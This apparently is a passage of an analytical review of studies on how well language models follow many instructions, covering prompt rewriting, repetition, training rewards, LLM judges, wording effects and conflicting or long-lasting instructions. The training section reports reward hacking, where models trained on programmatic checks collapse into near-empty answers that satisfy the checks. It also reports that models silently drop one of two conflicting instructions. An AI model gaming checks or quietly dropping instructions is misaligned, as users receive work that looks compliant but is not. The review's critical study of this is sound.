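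| Model | Fixed answers | Full written answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Hermes-4 70B with reasoning | 68% | 60% |

The earlier turns cause the model to fail at something it can easily do. There is only one instruction here, so neither a limit on the number of instructions nor multiplying errors can explain the failures. Reasoning may help because the model restates the instruction just before it answers, but Hermes sometimes reasoned correctly that it should follow the instruction and then gave the answer that fit the pattern anyway.

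Larger models were not reliably better at resisting the pattern. With fixed answers, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time, while the much larger Qwen3 235B followed it 1% of the time. Gemma 3 12B also did better than Gemma 3 27B, at 26% against 8%, although the order reversed for full written answers. Asking models to predict what they would do before answering, which is a little like planning, made almost no difference on average across 13 models, though it helped GPT-5.2 and hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6.

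Another remedy is to remove the model's earlier replies from the conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared conversations that kept these replies with ones that left them out. In 34 cases a model completed the task only without its earlier replies, and in five it did so only with them. Mistral 7B tended to keep asking for more information when its earlier requests were left in the conversation, but answered when they were removed.

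### Rewriting the list

Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set of instructions in a single call. The model grouped the instructions by type, merged those that overlapped and stated which had priority when two conflicted. It presented them as a numbered checklist that ended with a reminder to verify every item. A developer can store the rewritten version and reuse it across questions.

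Averaged over sets of eight to 20 instructions, rewriting raised the per-instruction rate by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini, the weakest of the three models, and by 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet's own rate fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. To see whether the wording mattered, the researchers also tried padding the original prompt with extra text and sorting the instructions by type without rewriting them. These are the results with 20 instructions:

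| Prompt | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 45.3% | 62.7% |
| Padded | 21.2% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| Sorted by type | 21.4% | 46.3% | 50.1% |
| Rewritten | 32.2% | 50.3% | 56.0% |

The controls rule out length and order as explanations for GPT-5-mini's gain. The evidence that rewriting itself helped is weaker for Gemini, because padding alone produced more than half of its five-point gain. Anand and Chattaraj point out that the rewritten prompt beat both controls for every model, but it harmed Sonnet's performance and beat the controls there only because they did more harm.

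The rewrite may also have helped GPT-5-mini choose which instructions to give up, since large sets usually include pairs that can't both be followed, such as JSON and headings. A note that prioritises headings and bullet lists over JSON could raise the score without making the model any better at following compatible instructions. The researchers suggest a version that drops one instruction from each conflicting pair and tells the user. That would be more useful to the council officer than a prompt that leaves the model to break one without telling them.

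The researchers repeated the comparison at 20 instructions with three models from each of three developers. The strongest model in each family gained little or nothing, and across all nine models the gain correlated at −0.85 with the original score. Part of that correlation comes from how the gain is calculated. It is the new score minus the original one, so a model that happened to score low on the original prompt would tend to show a larger gain, and the researchers ran this comparison only once per model. They also didn't compare the rewrite with a prompt written by a competent person.

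Resolving conflicts between instructions has a limited effect when a prompt contains many of them. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) scored how strongly the pairs of instructions in each prompt clashed. Compliance was lower for prompts with more conflict, but the link weakened as the number of instructions grew. The paper suggests that this is partly because a long list is hard to follow even when its instructions don't clash. GPT-5-mini still missed about two thirds of the 20 instructions after the rewrite, so almost none of its answers would have followed all 20.

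### Saying it twice

Repeating an instruction is even simpler than rewriting it. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (Lavrenko, 2026) tested seven models on 300 multiple-choice medical questions, with an instruction to work through eight steps under set headings. The steps included listing the facts, giving a provisional answer, comparing it with the best alternative and reconsidering. The instruction appeared in the system prompt, before the question, after the question, or in more than one of these places.

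With one copy, 90.2% of answers passed a program's tests for all eight steps. With two, 93.2% did. Placement mattered about as much as repetition:

| Position of the instruction | All eight steps present |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 88.8% |
| Before the question | 92.6% |
| After the question | 89.3% |
| System prompt and before the question | 91.5% |
| Before and after the question | 93.5% |
| System prompt and after the question | 94.5% |
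| All three | 93.2% |

A single copy just before the question worked better than two copies before it. Adding a second copy after the question worked best.

Most of the answers that repetition fixed had probably been close to complete without it. Lavrenko reports the average number of steps completed and the share of complete answers, so we can calculate how many steps the incomplete answers missed. They missed an average of 1.9 steps with one copy and 2.3 with two, though fewer answers were incomplete with two. We would expect this if the second copy mainly fixed answers that had missed a single step.

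The improvement was also hard for a reader to see. Lavrenko had one of the study's authors compare 30 pairs of answers. In each pair, the program had failed the answer with fewer copies and passed the one with more, but the author did not know which was which. The author preferred the passing answer in ten pairs and saw no difference in the other 20.

The models answered 60.21% of the medical questions correctly whether the prompt contained one copy of the eight-step procedure or two. With two copies, they were slightly more likely to commit to an answer before the step that called for one (2.3% of answers, up from 1.5%). The procedure itself doesn't seem to have improved accuracy, since the models scored 60.9% with no such instruction.

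### Training that rewards only the checks

Training can change how reliably a model follows each instruction, but the result depends on what the training rewards. *LIFT* compares two training sets, IFTrain and LIFT-Train. IFTrain, released with the IFBench test, gives a full reward when an answer passes every programmatic check and almost nothing otherwise, whether or not the answer does what the user asked. In LIFT-Train, a model also judges whether each section covers the required content, and this judgment makes up much of the reward.

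AI21 trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B on each set for 180 steps of reinforcement learning:

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT's own test | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Training on each set raised scores a lot on the kind of test it resembles and little elsewhere. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench resemble neither set, and scores on them changed by less than two points. *LIFT* treats the small rises after LIFT-Train and the small falls after IFTrain as evidence for its own method, but differences this small could be chance. The 40-point gain may be inflated because the same judging model graded the answers in training and in the test. That judge accepts more than half of bad answers, so the model could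 have learned to write answers that the judge accepts but a person would reject.

The change in the answers during training is more convincing. At the start of the IFTrain run, the median answer to held-back prompts had 114 words. This fell to 28.5 by step 180 and 18 by step 390, by which time the reward had reached its maximum. One prompt asked how many solutions an equation has and required quotation marks nested three levels deep, but the reward depended only on the quotation marks. Some answers contained little more than the words or symbols that the checks required. Later ones included empty section headings and long repetitions of a single phrase.

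By step 390, 38% of answers in the IFTrain run had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. No answers in the LIFT-Train run did, and the median answer there stayed between 389 and about 530 words. Longer answers are expected from LIFT-Train because it asks for whole documents. But a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's, also avoided the collapse into very short answers. The topics still differed, so this isn't a perfect control.

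A model trained like this might give the council officer three short bullets, one of them containing "timetable", without explaining why passenger numbers fell.

Training on one kind of instruction can still improve performance on another. When AI21 trained Qwen3 32B only on instructions for particular sections, its score on whole-document instructions rose from 0.60 to 0.81. Training only on whole-document instructions raised its score on section instructions from 0.69 to 0.80. Training on both raised each score to around 0.9. Ordering the training prompts from easy to hard made no difference.

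### Training models to ignore irrelevant text

Training can also cause a weakness that later training has to fix. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes training a model on questions about supplied documents to prepare it for long prompts. The model scored higher on standard long-document tests but came to rely too much on whatever documents it received.

Yandex asked factual questions with and without related documents that didn't contain the answer. The documents lowered the score by 30–40% relative to its original level. After Yandex added training questions with irrelevant documents, the drop shrank to 10%. The improvement came from a change in the training data, so a model of this size could avoid much of the original drop. However, none of the test documents were useful, so a model could have done well by ignoring them all. Yandex doesn't give a matching figure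 for documents that contain the answer.

*Lost in the Noise* rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information before answering, as well as for answering correctly, to encourage it to use the right source. The table gives the average scores when prompts contained the misleading passages.

| Model | No extra training | Imitating example answers | Rewarding correct answers | Also rewarding the right source |
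|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Training on example answers made both Qwen models worse, apparently because they lost some of their existing skills. Rewarding correct answers helped the two smaller models considerably, and rewarding the right source added about two points for each model. Scores on clean prompts also improved, so the gains are partly general.

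The averages also exaggerate the DeepSeek model's improvement. They are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, and most of the rise from 6.3 to 25.6 comes from one tool-use test, where the model's score rose from 0.8% to 7.2%. The reported 55% gain for Qwen3 4B with unrelated documents also looks like an arithmetic error, because the 11 scores behind it give a gain of 25%.

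Changing the prompt had much less effect. Extra guidance on how to use the documents barely changed the Qwen3 30B model's scores and had mixed effects on the two smaller models. Methods that had a model reorganise or filter the context didn't help noticeably either, partly because the filtering model sometimes removed information the task needed. The simple keyword filter in *Self-Study Reconsidered* worked much better, but it only had to find passages that looked like instructions.

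### Better reliability or another chance

Of these remedies, only training greatly raised the per-instruction rate, and mainly for instructions similar to those in the training set. The rewriter also raised it for GPT-5-mini, though perhaps by changing which impossible instructions the model gave up. DeepSeek improved with a higher output limit, but probably because the lower limit had kept it from showing what it could already do. Reasoning made models much better at following a single instruction despite a contrary pattern, but there is little evidence on whether it helps with long lists of instructions.

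Retries, self-correction and repetition mostly recover borderline cases, which may be enough for the council officer. The officer has four instructions, a model that sometimes meets them all and a program that counts the words, so asking for a few more drafts takes little effort and will usually produce one that complies. With 80 rules, five drafts would probably all fail, since hardly any answer in Eliav's test was perfect at that number.

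## Whether test results carry over to real prompts

GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words when a prompt listed 5,000 of them, but when a prompt contained seven instructions of different kinds, fewer than half of its answers followed all seven. The first result suggests that the model would easily handle a prompt with 40 instructions, while the second suggests that it would rarely follow all of them, so anyone writing such a prompt needs to know which test it resembles.

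### Why 5,000 and seven can both be right

The two tests differ in at least three ways:

| | Arize | Vasileva |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Each requires one listed word | 36 types, such as a sentence count, a banned letter or numbers that add up to a set total |
| Success rate | Share of listed words included | Share of answers that meet every instruction |
| Where they apply | Any one place in a long report | Often the whole of a short text |

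The choice of success rate explains part of the gap, since nearly every report with 5,000 required words left some out. But Arize gives 100% at 500 required words, so most of those reports were probably complete. Counting only perfect answers would therefore lower GPT-5.5's limit from 5,000 to somewhere above 500, which is still at least 70 times seven.

The difficulty of the individual instructions doesn't seem to explain the rest. Vasileva sorted prompts into thirds by how hard their instructions were. With one instruction, models complied 94% of the time in the easiest third and 44% in the hardest. With nine to 12 instructions, full compliance was about 1.5% in both.

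The instructions all apply to the same few sentences, which probably matters more. When one of these prompts sets a word count, the target is between 40 and 60 words. In a text that short, replacing one word to avoid a banned letter can remove a required word or break a limit on word length.

Eliav's test, with rules mostly about single words in a short essay, falls between the two. Claude Sonnet 5's share of perfect answers fell below half between 20 and 40 rules. The comparison is rough because the model is different and not all the rules concern single words, but it suggests that a short text lowers the limit from hundreds of words to tens, and that mixing kinds of instruction lowers it further. Confirming this would take one experiment that changes each of these factors separately.

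Kutomanov argues that the number of instructions measures a prompt's load only if the instructions are indivisible, independent and alike, which they rarely are in real prompts. Kutomanov proposes expressing any prompt's load as an equivalent number of word-replacement rules. Someone would first have to work out how many of these rules add as much load as a word limit, for example.

### When a model does the checking

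GPT-4o, as a judge of ten-instruction answers, was far more lenient than a fixed program. *When Instructions Multiply* found a large gap at five instructions too. These are the shares of answers that each passed on every instruction:

| Instructions | Program | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

If GPT-4o accepted every answer the program accepted, it also accepted 57% of the failing answers to five-instruction prompts and 56% of those to ten-instruction prompts. The scores were more inflated at ten instructions mainly because more answers failed. But an answer to a ten-instruction prompt usually contains more errors, so a careful judge should have caught a larger share of the failures.

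The council officer has the same problem when asking a model whether the bus item meets all four requirements. A text editor's word counter is a better check on the item's length.

### One requirement in several wordings

Test designers usually write each instruction in one fixed way. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested whether the wording matters. They asked 100 short questions and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, always with the same program counting the words. These are the average results for 11 models:

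| Wording (N is the required number) | Answers with the right length |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |

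The last wording lowered compliance by 20.5 points compared with the plain one. Across a wider set of wordings that told models to avoid or exclude other lengths, compliance fell by 12.2 to 30.5 points.

Negative wording can't be the whole cause, because the double negative at the top of the table did as well as the plain instruction. In another test on nine models, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 18.2 points below the plain wording, even though it contains no negative. It is longer than the plain wording and gives the number last, and either difference could have lowered the score.

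Wording also changed how the models ranked. With "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of model pairs swapped order, and Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first to fifth. A small lead on a test with one fixed wording is therefore weak evidence that one model follows instructions better than another.

Zhan and colleagues capped answers at 120 tokens and ran GPT-5.5 without reasoning, which gave the models little chance to work out what an awkward sentence meant. Reasoning models may therefore be less sensitive to wording in ordinary use. Each prompt also had only one length instruction, so it is unclear whether wording matters more or less in a long list of instructions.

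Kutomanov cites a related test by Dong and colleagues, which counts a task as passed only if the model succeeds on several close variants of it. GPT-5 was the most robust model, but its score still fell by 18.3%. Some of that drop would occur even if wording had no effect, because a model is less likely to succeed on several variants than on one.

### Prompts from working agents

A software agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks, usually works from a long, fixed prompt that describes its job, tools and output format. For *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 50 such prompts from open-source projects and companies, including the one for the coding tool Cursor. They paired each with user requests that GPT-4o drafted and people rewrote. The 707 combined prompts average 1,723 words and 11.9 instructions.

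The best model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, met every instruction in only 27.2% of the prompts. OpenAI's o1-mini met the largest share of individual instructions, at 59.8%. Size made little difference in Llama 3.1, the only family tested at two sizes. The 70B model met every instruction in 20.9% of the prompts and the 8B model in 19.9%.

Multiplying the success rates for individual instructions doesn't predict these results. If o1-mini had followed each of 12 instructions independently 59.8% of the time, about 0.2% of its answers would have been perfect, but 26.9% were. Real prompts vary widely in length and difficulty, and many of the perfect answers probably came from the shorter or easier ones. Some instructions also apply only under certain conditions, and Qi and colleagues left these out when the conditions weren't met. An average rate across such varied prompts is a poor guide to how often any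 particular prompt will succeed.

Conditional instructions, such as including a certain keyword if the output exceeds 100 words, were also the hardest kind. The o1-mini model followed 37.5% of them, compared with 80.8% of the requirements conveyed through examples. Tests that consist of word counts and keywords contain few conditional instructions, which may be one reason GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval but only 58.5% here.

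GPT-4o judged the instructions that a program couldn't check, so the true rates may be lower. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, though, and current ones should do better. Kutomanov describes a newer test, AdvancedIF, which has 1,645 conversations written by experts, each with up to 20 criteria. GPT-5 with reasoning met all the criteria in 77.9% of the conversations. The difference between 27% and 78% doesn't measure progress, because the two tests use different prompts and a model judges every criterion in AdvancedIF.

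### Does the layout of a long file matter?

Programmers often give a coding agent a configuration file of standing rules, and advice on how to write one is plentiful. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested some of it in 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly running Claude Sonnet 4.6. One rule in the file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". McMillan then varied four features of the file and measured how many functions had the comment:

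| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five places from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| A contradicting rule in another file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four features had a detectable effect. A further analysis favoured no effect for length and contradiction. The evidence is weaker for position and number of files, where the study could have missed differences of up to about six points.

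Most of the other lines in these files concerned other matters, which may explain why the result for length seems to conflict with tests in which every added instruction lowered the success rate of the others. Similarly, instructions for one section of a document barely affect another section. The study scored only one rule, so it doesn't show that the agent followed everything else in a 500-line file.

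The rule to add a comment to each function was trivial, yet the agent followed it for only about two-thirds of functions. It had clearly read the rule, because none of 1,669 functions had the comment when there was no configuration file. Compliance depended more on the coding task than on the file. It was 83% to 84% on two small tasks that usually needed one function, 71.3% when the agent built an analytics page with about 15 functions, and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar with about 17.

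A single line in the file can therefore give a model more than a dozen chances to fail, which a count of the instructions in the prompt doesn't capture. Across all the tasks, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. McMillan noticed this pattern only after seeing the data and asks for a replication. Compliance declined steeply on the analytics page but showed no steady decline on a task to add user logins.

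### Instructions that contradict each other

Long prompts often have several authors, whose instructions can conflict. For example, a council's template might ask for two paragraphs while the officer using it asks for three bullet points. *Position, Role or Label?* tested 14 open models on such conflicts, using tasks where a reply can follow only one of several instructions.

Its load experiment varied the number of instructions and the number of conflicts separately. The prompts contained two to 12 instructions, and filler text kept the length the same when only the number of conflicts changed. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often a model followed any of the conflicting options:

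| Change to the prompt | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one conflict to three, among eight instructions | −4.0 | −1.0 | −8.8 |
| From two instructions to 12, with one conflict | +9.6 | −17.6 | +1.4 |

This is a null result too. Only Qwen3.5's layout-specific drop is clearly different from zero, and the figure rose again by about 12 points when the same 12 lines contained six conflicts. But the experiment used only ten sets of instructions, so it could have missed moderate effects. It also didn't score the instructions that weren't in conflict, which the models might have followed less well.

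The paper's larger experiments give better evidence of which instruction models follow. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message and a model followed one of them, it followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, it followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. At most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the instructions pointed out the conflict or hedged, although the keyword search for such replies may have missed a few.

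Stating which instruction has priority helped, and it helped larger models more. With reasoning on, the smallest Qwen3.5 model followed a numbered priority in 53.5% of the replies that chose either option, little better than chance. The 27B model did so in 98.5% of such replies and the 122B model in 95.4%. Counting replies that followed neither option as failures lowers the 27B model's rate to 87.1%.

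### Instructions that must last for 50 turns

An instruction given at the start of a conversation may have to hold for every later answer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) placed instructions from real conversations, such as a limit of 100 words or a ban on pronouns, in simulated conversations of 50 turns. It tested 11 models and counted an answer as a success if it met every instruction in force at that turn.

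| Instructions | Average drop from first turn to last | Drop for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, then up to three | 63% | 40% |

The paper's summary gives the drop for one instruction as "exceeding 11%", which is close to the drop for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but less than half the average. The 63% figure overstates the effect of time, because those conversations begin with one instruction and end with three. It is fairer to compare the two versions only once both have three instructions in force, and in that comparison models did worse when the instructions had arrived one by one.

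Some of the decline may have come from the researchers' software, which dropped the oldest turns when a conversation grew too long for a model. Those turns could include the one with the instruction. Canaverde and colleagues also ran a mixed version in which every active instruction had appeared within the last 15 turns, so none could be dropped. Accuracy still fell by 27% on average, and by 9% for Gemini.

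A model also judged these answers, but unlike GPT-4o, it erred mostly by rejecting correct ones. In a trial on single instructions, it wrongly rejected 11.5% of the answers written to comply and wrongly accepted only 0.7% of those written to break the instruction. At that rate, it would fail about 31% of answers that met all three instructions. This makes absolute scores too low, but it shouldn't create a decline over time unless the judge wrongly rejected more answers in later turns. Near misses are probably harder to judge than the deliberate violations in the trial.

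When a new instruction replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level even late in the conversation, so a long history doesn't stop a model from following a new instruction. This suggests that restating an old instruction should also help. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test which Kutomanov cites, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22.3 points. The benefit may not last, because in the 50-turn conversations accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start.

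### What a prompt writer can rely on

The safest guide to whether a model will follow a prompt's instructions is how much of the answer each one governs. A current model can include a long list of items if the answer has room for them. The council officer could ask for a full report that mentions all 60 bus routes and expect few omissions. The model is much more likely to break one of seven rules about the form of a single paragraph, so the prompt writer should drop the least important ones or plan to correct the result.

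It is also worth checking with a program wherever a program can decide whether an instruction was followed, since a judge that misses half the failures makes the results look better than they are. The writer also has to look for contradictory instructions, because the model will probably follow one without mentioning the conflict. If both instructions must stay, the prompt should state which has priority.

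Good evidence supports restating the rules during a long conversation and, at least for models that answer without reasoning, giving a required length in a short, direct sentence. There is less reason to move a rule around a configuration file or cut unrelated lines. It would be more useful to check whether the agent still follows the rule in the tenth function it writes.

None of the numerical limits carries over directly to real prompts. A prompt's writer would learn more from twenty or thirty trial runs of the actual prompt, on the model that will run it, than from any published limit.
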